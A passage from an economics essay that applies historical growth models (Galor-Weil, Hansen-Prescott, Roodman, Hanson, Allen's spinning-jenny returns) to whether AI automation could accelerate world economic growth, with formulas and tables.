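In Galor and Weil's model, if the population is constant after the take-off, schooling and technological change stop pushing each other up and income per person grows at a steady rate. Schooling and the growth rate of technology keep rising if the population grows, and decline if it shrinks. Galor and Weil made no firm prediction about which would happen.

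In a footnote they considered Jones's semi-endogenous alternative, in which technology and population both grow at constant rates in a stable steady state. If population growth fell, technology would grow more slowly, schooling would be worth less, and parents would have more children.

That correction has not yet appeared. American women had about 3.6 children each in 1960 and 1.62 in 2023, well below the 2.1 that keeps a population constant. More than half of the world's countries are now below that level, and Galor thinks fertility could stay there permanently. Technological progress would then slow in either version of the model, unless AI made up for the shrinking population.

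### If AI counts as extra people or extra skill

Galor and Weil left capital out of their model, so it has no machines. The simplest way to add AI is to count AI workers as part of L. L then grows as AI workers are added, even if the number of people is constant, and in the original version of the model the growth rate of technology rises with it. That rate need not rise without limit, because each extra worker adds less to it than the one before. With Jones's research equation, an AI workforce growing at a constant rate gives faster steady growth, and acceleration depends on the r + d condition from the last section.

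AI could also stand in for schooling (e in Galor and Weil's 2000 model). Galor and Weil suggest that there may be a physical limit to how much education a child can absorb, in which case the rise from two years of school to nine cannot be repeated many times. AI systems have no obvious limit of that kind. But population matters in the model because people invent, spread and buy new technology, and extra AI workers would add to demand only if somebody spent the income they earned. These claims about AI are inferences from the model.

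Galor has since made a similar argument himself, writing in 2024 that AI could speed up innovation even while the population shrinks. Galor (2026), *The Third Great Transition*, goes much further and presents AI as a third transformation, after the farming and industrial revolutions. Galor first asks why AI has improved so quickly without raising productivity growth. He argues that advances in AI run into diminishing returns relative to the frontier of technology, so AI capability and technology end up growing at the same rate and the economy looks stable. But the absolute level of AI capability keeps rising until it reaches a threshold at which AI can innovate without people, and the stable state disappears. Growth then either settles at a much higher steady rate or accelerates indefinitely.

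The structure closely matches that of the 2000 model. In both, a variable grows while the headline figures stay flat, and then the old equilibrium disappears. AI capability now plays the role that population played before 1800. Galor describes the build-up as inexorable and treats the outcome as more than a possibility.

The argument's weakness is that the theory is hard to test before the event. Galor expects steady productivity growth shortly before the jump, but we would also expect it if no threshold existed, so productivity statistics can't show whether there is one. Measurements of how much research AI can do without human help would be more informative.

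### If AI makes schooling less valuable

Galor and Weil's reasoning also allows for a gloomier possibility. They note that technology which saves skill would weaken the effect of technological change on schooling. Suppose AI handled every new method for us, so that education no longer helped people cope with change. Parents would stop paying for it. In the example above, they would go back to having 1.5 children each, and the population would grow by half in a generation, or about 1.6% a year if a generation is 25 years. With fewer educated people, there would also be fewer inventions. If technology improved by less than 1.6% a year, it would not make up for the shrinking amount of land per person, and income would sink back towards subsistence.

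The inference that growth would stall holds only if AI can replace educated workers in general but not researchers. That combination seems unlikely now that AI companies are automating their own research. If AI does the research too, technology no longer depends on schools, and income per person rises as long as technology grows faster than population.

The return of large families is doubtful as well. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models an economy in which firms invest in AI and households choose how many children to have. Better AI raised births modestly by making workers more productive and so raising their wages. Births fell only when AI replaced labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. The model leaves out the link that matters most here, because parents don't choose how much schooling to give their children. It also treats the improvement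 in AI as a temporary boost that fades.

History also gives a reason to doubt that AI will soon make schooling worthless. Galor and Weil concede that parts of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled workers in the long run, but they argue that any new technology raises demand in the short run for people who can work out how to use it, until it becomes routine. AI could therefore reduce the need for skill in the long run and still raise the value of education for decades, if it kept changing how people work. The value of schooling would collapse only if AI also did the work of adapting to new technology.

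Responding to the 2025 Nobel prize for work on innovation, Galor (2026) argues in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* that most societies took off when they acquired skills, lowered their birth rates and adapted to change, and that invention at the technological frontier mattered less. The paper does not discuss AI, but if he is right, AI that supplies cheap expertise could help poor countries catch up with rich ones even if it invents nothing. World output would rise a great deal, but this would be a level effect, because the boost would end once the gap had closed.

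## If growth rose when production stopped needing land, would it rise again without labour?

Kremer's model and Galor and Weil's explain the escape from stagnation by changes in the number of people or in their schooling. Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998) explains it by a change in production methods. Farms need land and factories need hardly any, so once factories become productive enough to be profitable, land stops holding incomes down. The title refers to Robert Solow, whose standard model of modern growth includes machines and workers but no land.

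### A technology that waits until it pays

In Hansen and Prescott's model, farms and factories make the same good. Farms use land, workers and capital (tools, machines and buildings), with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Factories use only workers and capital:

factory output = B · K^θ · L^(1−θ)

B is the productivity of factories, K is capital, L is labour and θ is the weight of capital, set at 0.4. Productivity grows at a constant rate both on farms and in factories, for reasons the model does not explain.

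A firm opens a factory only if it can cover its costs. If w is the wage and m is the yearly rent on a unit of capital, that requires

B > (m/θ)^θ · (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

The right-hand side is the cost per unit of output, using the cheapest mix of workers and machines, if B were 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 3. A factory with a productivity of 1 would then spend three sacks of grain on workers and machines for every sack it produced, so nobody would build one until productivity had tripled.

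Better farming doesn't raise this hurdle, because in a Malthusian economy population growth cancels its effect on wages, and the rent on capital stays constant too. The hurdle therefore stays at 3 while B climbs. Hansen and Prescott have B grow by about 1.2% a year, so it triples in 92 years. At a tenth of that rate it would take about nine centuries, but any positive rate is eventually enough. In their published 2002 version, they again call the transition inevitable as long as productivity grows. The one exception they allow is that bad policies could hold factory productivity down and so delay the switch, perhaps for ever.

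Living standards rise after the switch because factories use no input in fixed supply, as farms use land, so population growth stops lowering wages. In the simulation, farms' share of the economy's workers and capital falls to 1% within three generations of 35 years each, and growth in output per person climbs towards 2% a year. Land also loses value relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

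The model is better at explaining why technical progress began to raise incomes than why progress became fast. Hansen and Prescott chose the 1.2% annual improvement in factory methods to match income growth since the Second World War, while farming methods in the model improve by only about 0.09% a year. Factory methods therefore improve at modern speed for centuries before anybody uses them. If they had improved only as slowly as farming methods, the same switch would have left income per person growing by about 0.15% a year. The model also takes the later fall in birth rates from historical data without explaining it.

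### What English wages and rents show

The claim of inevitability depends on productivity growing at all, and England had no such growth until about 1600, according to Bouscasse and colleagues (2025). They used the real wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of population for each decade from 1250. While techniques stay the same, plagues and recoveries move wages and population along a single curve, with lower wages when the population is larger. If wages rise above that curve, techniques must have improved.

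Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the slope of the curve by using the Black Death of 1348 as a natural experiment. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law capped wages at pre-plague levels. Each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. The date of 1600, when England began to move above the curve, is approximate. Their simplest model gives a 60% probability that the change came before 1640 and 73% that it came before 1680. They also cannot rule out that productivity was already growing before 1600 at about 0.04% a year, the rate Kremer's population data imply.

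Bouscasse and colleagues added data on land rents and the capital stock for the years after 1760 to estimate how much land mattered in production. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and capital also grew quickly. If production had needed as much land as before, rents should have soared, but they rose only modestly. The researchers infer that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860, while labour's rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and capital's from 0.23 to 0.35.

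They credit the steam engine, which let coal replace energy that people once had to grow. In 1700, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales. By 1850 their share had fallen to about 7%, although the amount of energy they supplied had risen by nearly half. The economy still needed land, but most of its growth no longer depended on it.

If Bouscasse and colleagues had held land's weight in production constant, they would have estimated productivity growth in the early nineteenth century at 16% a decade instead of 5%. They concede that whether the difference counts as productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. They also assume that workers and landlords earned what their labour and land added to output, which is a strong assumption for pre-industrial England.

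*Accounting for Breakout in Britain* (Tepper and Borowiecki, 2013) shows why a lower weight on land matters. The fastest population growth that an economy can absorb without becoming poorer is roughly its productivity growth divided by land's weight. With Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, this formula gives a limit for England of about 0.4% a year between 1600 and 1800 and about 1.7% a year by 1860. The population grew by about 1% a year between 1740 and 1860, which was too fast for the economy of 1750 but well within the capacity of the economy of 1860. This fits the path of wages, which stagnated in the eighteenth century and rose in the nineteenth. Tepper and Borowiecki's own estimates show a similar jump, which they attribute mainly to better technology and the move out of farming, with minor roles for coal, capital and trade.

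On this evidence, rising incomes did not depend on falling birth rates. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold if land had kept its earlier weight in production, and 19-fold with its 1860 weight, even without the demographic transition.

### Labour in the place of land

Hansen and Prescott do not discuss AI, and Bouscasse and colleagues mention it only in passing, so the analogy here is an inference from their work. Labour today resembles land in 1750 because it has a large weight in production, about two-thirds, and spending more cannot quickly increase its supply. AI that could do people's jobs would correspond to the factory, a second technology that firms adopt once it is profitable.

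Trammell and Korinek derive a cost condition for this switch that closely resembles Hansen and Prescott's. Firms invest in either ordinary equipment or machines that do a worker's whole job, whichever earns more. Wages rise as the economy grows, so these machines would eventually become profitable even if they never got cheaper.

In the United States, the threshold is roughly a million dollars. A machine that did everything an average worker does would be worth buying if it cost less than that and lasted as long as other equipment. Output was about 29 trillion dollars in 2024, the labour force is about 165 million, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the capital stock at 70 trillion dollars. If labour's weight is 0.7, an average worker earns about 123,000 dollars a year, and capital earns about 12% a year before wear and tear. Dividing the worker's earnings by that return gives the million-dollar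 figure.

Removing the need for labour could raise growth more than removing the need for land did. Land no longer limited factories, but they still needed workers, whose numbers have never grown by much more than 2% a year. If machines replaced the workers too, producers could use output to get more of almost every input. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology improves at a steady rate and population is constant, output eventually grows at that rate divided by the combined weight of the fixed inputs. The table applies their formula to productivity growth of 1% a year.

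| Weight of fixed inputs | Example | Output growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | labour today | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | labour after losing half its weight | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | natural resources alone | 20 |
| 0 | no fixed input | rises without limit |

Land's weight in English production fell by only about half in a century. If labour's weight also fell by half, growth would double, which would be historic but far from explosive. For growth to reach 20%, machines would have to take over nearly all work.

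### How fast could machines multiply?

Automating production would raise growth even if research stayed exactly as it is. Suppose machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Output is then proportional to capital, and both grow at the same rate:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If people save 30% of output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, growth is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 7% a year. That is more than twice today's world growth rate, even without new ideas. Growth of 30% would require output per unit of capital of (0.30 + 0.05) / 0.3, or about 1.17, which means machines would have to produce their own value in about ten months instead of two and a half years. Without that increase, saving half of output would raise growth only to 15%.

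American output per unit of capital is also about 0.4 today, but the ratio could be higher or lower in an automated economy. Today 165 million people, who do not count as capital, help produce that output. An automated economy would have to build its workers, and counting them as capital would lower the ratio. But if they were cheap enough, firms could use many more of them with each building and machine, which would raise it.

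Erdil and Besiroglu's model of this trade-off lets us estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be. The table restates their formula in terms of output per dollar of capital, counting AI workers as capital and assuming 30% saving and 5% depreciation.

| Cost of an AI worker, dollars | Output per dollar of capital | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 0.65 | 14 |
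| 21,500 | 1.17 | 30 |

AI workers therefore become profitable at a far higher price than the one at which they cause explosive growth. At a million dollars each, machines working without people could not produce enough to replace themselves as they wore out. AI could start replacing workers long before growth changed much, just as land's weight in English production began to fall decades before wages rose quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 15,000 dollars for computing power equal to a human brain is well below the threshold in the table, but it covers only computing and electricity. An AI plumber or nurse would also need a robot body.

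Research still affects how quickly growth rises. If ordinary technical progress raised output per unit of capital by 2% a year, growth would take about 54 years to rise from 7% to 30%. If automated research raised it by 20% a year, the same rise would take about six years.

Automating research but not production raises long-run growth much less. Trammell and Korinek assume a return to research of about a third, as Bloom and colleagues estimated. The steady growth rate of technology then rises from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With population growth of 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. Production still needs people, so their number continues to limit how fast the economy can grow. Trammell and Korinek say a burst of automated research could nonetheless matter a lot, because it would lead sooner to machines that automate production.

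### Where the analogy is weakest

Labour has far more uses than land had. Land mainly supplied things such as food, fodder, firewood and wool, and the steam engine replaced it in one large use, supplying energy. Workers diagnose illnesses, lay bricks, argue in court and look after children, and no single machine has ever threatened all these jobs at once. The analogy therefore depends on AI being much more general than the steam engine. Otherwise the tasks that cannot be automated limit total output, and growth rises much less.

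New kinds of work also appear as old ones disappear, which has kept people employed through earlier waves of automation. Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could do the new jobs too. This is convincing for tasks where only the result matters, but less so where customers want a person to do the work. Korinek has suggested that childcare, sport, the arts and religious services might keep human workers for that reason.

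There is little sign that labour's weight has begun to fall as land's did. In 2021 William Nordhaus looked for early evidence of an economic take-off driven by computers and found that capital's share of income had risen only modestly, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Trammell and Korinek report that updating his analysis to 2025 does not change the result. Capital still receives about a third of income and labour about two-thirds.

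But a steady share is weak evidence about the future. In Hansen and Prescott's model, land's share stays at exactly 0.3 until the first factory opens, so someone watching it would have had no warning. Labour's overall share could even stay constant during a take-off. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, while people still earn two-thirds of the income from making consumer goods. If capital grew by 30% a year, consumption would grow by about 10%, and labour's share of consumer spending would not change.

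The industries that make robots, chips and computers are therefore a better place to look. If the labour needed along their whole supply chain fell towards zero, capital could begin to reproduce itself. Trammell and Korinek examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence of this so far.

Land, energy or materials could also replace labour as the limit on growth. When land's weight in production fell in England, that weight moved to labour and capital in nearly equal parts, and labour became the main input that spending could not increase. Removing labour would shift weight to whichever input was scarce next. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising, so Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future.

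Resources' share of income could rise if machines are poor substitutes for them. In Trammell and Korinek's least favourable case, it rises towards 100%, and output can then grow only as fast as people or AI systems learn to get more from each tonne of material and kilowatt-hour of energy. They still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before that happens. Studies of energy use suggest that firms find it hard to replace energy with other inputs in the short run and much easier over longer periods. England had a century to reduce its dependence on land. An economy doubling every two or three years would have much less time to adapt, so a resource that takes a small share of income at 3% growth might become a serious limit at 30%.

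## Does the long-run record show smooth acceleration or separate jumps?

The theories in the last three sections imply different patterns in the record of world output. If more people always meant more ideas, the growth rate should have risen along with the size of the economy for thousands of years. If growth rose when production stopped needing land, the record should show a long period of slow growth and then a sudden increase. David Roodman and the economist Robin Hanson have fitted these two patterns to estimates of world output and extended them into the future.

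### One accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model around the equation

growth rate of output = s · Y^B + δ

Y is world output, s is a constant and δ is a small, steady loss as things wear out. The exponent B measures how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth rate. If B is 0, size has no effect, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple population model.

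Roodman also added random shocks to the model. Their effects last, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He fitted the model to estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations from the same starting point, chance greatly changes the date of the take-off. One simulation takes off before 3000 BC, and others still have not by AD 5000.

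When extended beyond 2019, the model projects that output will go to infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. It gives an even chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) had earlier estimated 2052, give or take ten years. Both estimates rely on much the same ancient population figures, so their agreement adds little evidence.

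Roodman's companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), treats his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that some neglected factor must eventually take over. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the take-off ended in collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most likely cause of another growth explosion.

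### Where the curve misses

The model fits the industrial era worst. Roodman fitted it to data ending in 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier unexpectedly high figures to the data. Since 1960, output has been lower and lower relative to the simulations. Chance misses would be high or low in no particular order, so Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

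The recent shortfall matters more for forecasting. Leaving out the shocks and the small loss term, the equation implies that

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left before infinity)

With 28 years left in 2019, the forecast implies growth of about 6.5% a year at that point. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, so the forecast starts from a growth rate the world has not reached. The median date has also moved later as data were added. It was 2031 when Roodman stopped the data in 2000, and it is now about 2051 if output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019 and the other estimates still hold.

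Extrapolations of population have done worse. The population growth rate has roughly halved since its peak in 1968, so von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population in 2026 was far off. Roodman's model, fitted to population instead of output, gives a median date of 2175 for infinite population.

### Three growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a series of economies that each grow at a constant rate. Each new economy starts tiny and eventually overtakes the old one. Suppose one bank account holds 1,000 dollars and earns 0.1% a year, while another holds one cent and earns 10%. After 97 years the second account still holds less than a tenth as much as the first, but 26 years later it holds more. Total savings barely grow for a century and then take off, although neither interest rate changes.

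Hanson fitted this idea to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

His three-mode model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a simple accelerating curve. But it has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

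The last row of the table looks odd because doubling every 6.3 years means growth of about 11% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson explains this by arguing that farming and industry complement each other, so the change between them is very gradual. In his equation, growth at the moment of overtaking is the average of the two modes' rates, which is about 5.5% a year for 2020. Hanson's preferred version therefore puts present growth far too high, as Roodman's model does.

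A simpler version, which adds the modes together, has output doubling every 15 years in the industrial mode. It needs a fourth mode between farming and industry, with output doubling every 58 years, which Hanson finds hard to interpret. But using only data up to 1900, it predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicts 22-fold.

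To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had, roughly 150 to 240 times. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simpler version gives anything from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had given a doubling time between one month and four years, while the abstract of Hanson's final version describes a mode that doubles in days. His possible dates for the change to the next mode include 2067, 2075 and 2120, but another of his methods gives 1976 and 1996.

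These forecasts rest on only two transitions between human economies, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson adds a third by counting the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier growth mode, though he concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

### Does growth rise in proportion to size?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the claim that growth accelerated smoothly, with the growth rate rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population up to 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, which allows a constant growth rate but excludes one proportional to population.

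Roodman replied that what matters is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1, and Garfinkel agreed. The table shows why, using Roodman's equation without shocks or losses.

| B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for all later doublings, if the next takes 20 years | Time for growth to rise from 3% to 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | endless | never |
| 0.55 | 68% | 43 years | 55 years |
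| 1 | 50% | 20 years | 30 years |

If B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a constant proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. A lower positive B delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

Garfinkel's range for B runs from slightly below 0 almost to Roodman's estimate, so the record before 1700 is compatible with anything from no acceleration to nearly as much as Roodman found.

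### How the ancient figures came about

Historians calculated ancient output by multiplying estimated population by a guess at income per person. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied four million people by Maddison's bare-subsistence income of 400 dollars a year, which gives 1.6 billion dollars. He took Maddison's incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and assumed that income rose and fell with population in between. In his series, income per person therefore drops between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans grew richer after the Black Death.

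Some of the population figures are based on evidence, such as Chinese and Roman censuses and studies of how many people a type of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied most of Kremer's and Roodman's figures, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because the authors copied and adjusted one another's work. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC through 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph.

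Figures for earlier periods are less reliable. For around 750,000 BC, Hanson used the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people. Roodman noticed that multiplying the area and density in Weiss's paper gives nearly ten million.

Errors of this size hardly affect Roodman's forecast. The margins of error he used run from 100% for 10,000 BC through 75% for the year 1 to 25% for 1700. When he lowered every figure by a factor based on its margin, the median forecast date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them all it moved to 2043. But his result depends mostly on the huge gap between ancient and modern growth, which nobody disputes. The two readings disagree about what happened in between, where the errors matter a great deal.

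The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the smooth reading in reply to Garfinkel, showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same rate would imply a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is believable without any acceleration. An error of about 50% in the estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the evidence of acceleration, and the margin of error for that year is 75%. Christiano accepted that this part of the record can't support either side.

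Garfinkel also looked for independent evidence in archaeologists' estimates of past populations, which are based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Several of these series show surges in different regions in different millennia, apparently when intensive farming began. Roodman found this the best part of the critique. Christiano doubted that the method works when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, and Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the series are nearly useless for this question. He gave up on genetic estimates after a reader pointed out that they measure the diversity of ancestors, which can shrink while the total population grows.

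### What else could decide between them?

The data are so poor that the choice between smooth acceleration and separate jumps depends heavily on which seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano favoured smooth acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions and fits the period since 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that the evidence from this period can't settle the question, because growth would also have risen throughout it if there had been a single transition lasting a few hundred years. He added that crops from the Americas probably caused part of the early surge.

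Garfinkel leaned towards a single transition because most prominent economic historians describe one. Britain industrialised while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people, made little technical progress. Farming societies also differed from industrial ones in their energy supply, transport, schooling, finance and use of science. Christiano objected that a long list of causes favours gradual change, since there is no obvious reason for them all to shift together. Garfinkel replied that they did shift within a few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why.

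Garfinkel's point about Britain and China is weaker against Roodman's model than against Kremer's simplest one, because Roodman's includes random shocks that can delay or advance a take-off by centuries. But a model that doesn't distinguish between countries still can't explain why Britain led.

Both sides ended with modest claims. Garfinkel called the two readings at least comparably plausible. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. He also objected that Hanson's modes have no theory behind them. Taken literally, the modes imply that the seeds of every later revolution already existed two million years ago. Garfinkel pointed out that economists do have models of single transitions, such as a switch from farms to factories.

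### What each reading implies for AI

On the smooth reading, AI workers could restart the loop that broke when births fell, and growth would accelerate again. Davidson calls this the default expectation for AI that can replace people in both production and research. But the table above suggests that the old loop was slow. If AI restored it at its historical strength, with B at 0.55, growth would take about 55 years to climb from today's 3% to 30%, so explosive growth would arrive around 2080 instead of 2043. It would come sooner if AI workers multiplied faster than people ever did. That is likely, because people can build them as fast as money and factories allow. This is an inference from Roodman's equation, and the historical record doesn't show how much faster the new loop would run.

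If growth came in separate jumps, a third is possible, but we can't identify its cause or reliably predict its date from the record. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, though this doesn't indicate when it would happen. Hanson suggested that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or a key technology becomes cheap enough, and mentioned computers that replace most human labour as a candidate. He based the computer example on other people's forecasts about computing, and it doesn't affect his growth curves.

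Davidson concludes from the growth figures alone that it would be strange to rule out another tenfold rise in world growth, since the rate rose tenfold between about 5000 BC and 1400 and tenfold again after that. He reports a survey in which experts forecast, on average, that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100. All of them gave at least a 90% chance that growth would be below 5%. The organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates. Forecasts depend on the starting date, with steady growth expected by those who start in 1900 and acceleration by those who start in 10,000 BC.

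Hanson's picture suggests where to look for early signs. If a new mode begins as a small part of the old economy, it should already be growing at its own fast rate before it affects the total. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI. An automated part of the economy that doubled every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about ten points a year or two later. World growth could therefore look normal until shortly before it rose. But Hanson warns that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them, so rapid growth in a small AI sector would not be enough to show that a new mode had begun. It would be more informative if the sector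 kept its pace after becoming large.

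## If high wages and cheap energy drew out the inventions, what do today's prices draw out?

Spinning machines spread through Lancashire in the 1770s but hardly at all through Normandy or Bengal, a difference that curves of world output can't explain. Robert Allen argues that the machines made money in Lancashire and lost it elsewhere. In his account, the industrial revolution was contingent on factor prices, the relative costs of labour, capital, land and energy. Eighteenth-century Britain had an unusual combination of expensive workers and cheap energy.

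### Why the machines paid in Britain first

Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, finds that British wages were high by several measures. At the exchange rate, British workers earned more than workers almost anywhere else. Labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times what a family needed for a bare diet of oats and beans, while those in most of Asia and in southern and central Europe earned barely enough for such a diet. The ratio of wages to equipment prices was similar in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages, but by the eighteenth century England's was up to two and a half times France's. Energy was so cheap near the coalfields that wages there were higher still relative to the price of fuel. Allen attributes the high wages to a trade boom, during which London grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800.

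High wages made labour-saving machines worth buying, but somebody first had to pay to develop them. The weaver James Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting the spinning jenny, and Allen thinks its development cost no more than £500, or ten years of a weaver's income. Developing Richard Arkwright's rival machine had cost £13,000 by 1774. Such spending made sense only if the inventor expected many buyers. Wages were also high in the Netherlands, but it had no cotton industry and so no market for a spinning machine.

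The last step in the argument is how the machines spread. The first versions barely covered their costs even in Britain. Engineers then improved them for decades, so that they used less of every input, including those that were cheap in Britain. Steam engines for pumping burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 but only 3 pounds in 1847, and by then the local price of coal hardly mattered. Once the improved machines were profitable at foreign prices, other countries adopted the latest versions and Britain lost its advantage.

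### Working out the return on a jenny

A jenny that spun 24 threads at once cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel cost about one. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated whether a woman who spun at home would have gained by buying one. The rate of return, i, is the number that solves

price of jenny = sum over ten years of (daily wage × days saved − upkeep) / (1 + i)^t

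where t is the year. Allen assumes that she works 250 days a year at 40% of full time, which makes 100 full days, and that the jenny triples her output per day. She can then spin the same yarn in 33 days and saves 67. At the English wage of 6¼ pence a day, the saving is worth about 417 pence a year, or 333 after upkeep. On a jenny costing 840 pence, that is a return of 38% a year. Other investments paid about 15%, so she should buy it.

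In France, the same 67 days were worth 600 sous, upkeep cost 280 sous, and the jenny cost 2,800, so the return was 2.5%. Allen puts it at −5.2% in India, although he had to guess the Indian price of a jenny. The number of machines in use fits the calculation. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support, although a French official had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and had it copied.

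The inputs are uncertain. Allen took the upkeep costs, for example, from hand-operated spinning machines that Indian villagers used in the 1950s. Because of this uncertainty, he calculated the return for nine combinations of working hours and productivity. The return in England ranged from 12% to 59%, and in France it reached 15% in only one of the nine.

Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, converted the French figures to pence and changed the inputs one at a time.

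| Case | Price of jenny, pence | Daily wage, pence | Return, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 840 | 6.25 | 38 |
| France | 1,450 | 4.66 | 2.5 |
| French wage, English jenny | 840 | 4.66 | 24 |
| English wage, French jenny | 1,450 | 6.25 | 13.5 |
| France, with longer use | 1,450 | 4.66 | 18 |
| Philadelphia | 1,500 | 9.375 | 29.5 |

A French spinner who could have bought a jenny at the English price would have profited from it, so low wages alone did not keep the jenny out of France. Expensive machinery mattered at least as much. This is compatible with Allen's theory, which is about wages relative to the price of equipment, but not with the simpler claim that high wages explain the invention. If spinners worked half of each day for 300 days a year, the jenny was profitable even at French prices.

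Judging by the Philadelphia figure, Americans had good reason to invent the jenny themselves. Crafts thinks the American market may have been too small, or skills there too scarce. Gragnolati and colleagues centre their own explanation on market size. They argue that for some time only England could sell enough extra yarn to cover the cost of the machines.

The theory is weakest at explaining timing, since on Crafts's figures the spinning jenny would already have been profitable in 1650. Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, argues that a rise in women's wages around 1700 made spinning machinery much more profitable, but Hargreaves did not build the jenny until the 1760s. Wages were also high in the late Middle Ages, and no industrial revolution followed. Allen accepts that the supply of capable inventors helps to explain the difference. The share of English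 adults who could sign their names rose from about 6% in 1500 to 53% in 1800.

### What if spinners simply made more yarn?

Allen assumed that a spinner who bought a jenny would make the same amount of yarn in less time. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, point out that she would then use her expensive machine only 33 days a year. If she kept her old hours and sold three times as much yarn, the return would be 138.8% in England and 53.5% in France. The jenny would have been profitable in both countries, and the French failure to adopt it would again be a puzzle.

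Allen (2011) responded to this objection in *The Spinning Jenny*, and he later agreed that constant hours were the more realistic assumption. But he argued that, once the other steps in making yarn were included, the jenny was profitable only in England. By his estimates, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of work, of which spinning took only one. Most of the rest went on carding, which means combing the raw cotton into loose strands. If the jenny tripled the speed of spinning and nothing else changed, a pound of yarn would still take 1.4 days, so output would rise by only about half. For a woman who does all the steps herself for 100 days a year, putting Allen's figures into the same formula gives a return of about 22% in England and a loss in France, though Allen did not make this calculation himself.

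Carding is an early example of a weak link, a task that limits total output no matter how fast the other tasks become. The French could have profited from the jenny if they had also been able to card cotton cheaply.

### Was British labour really expensive?

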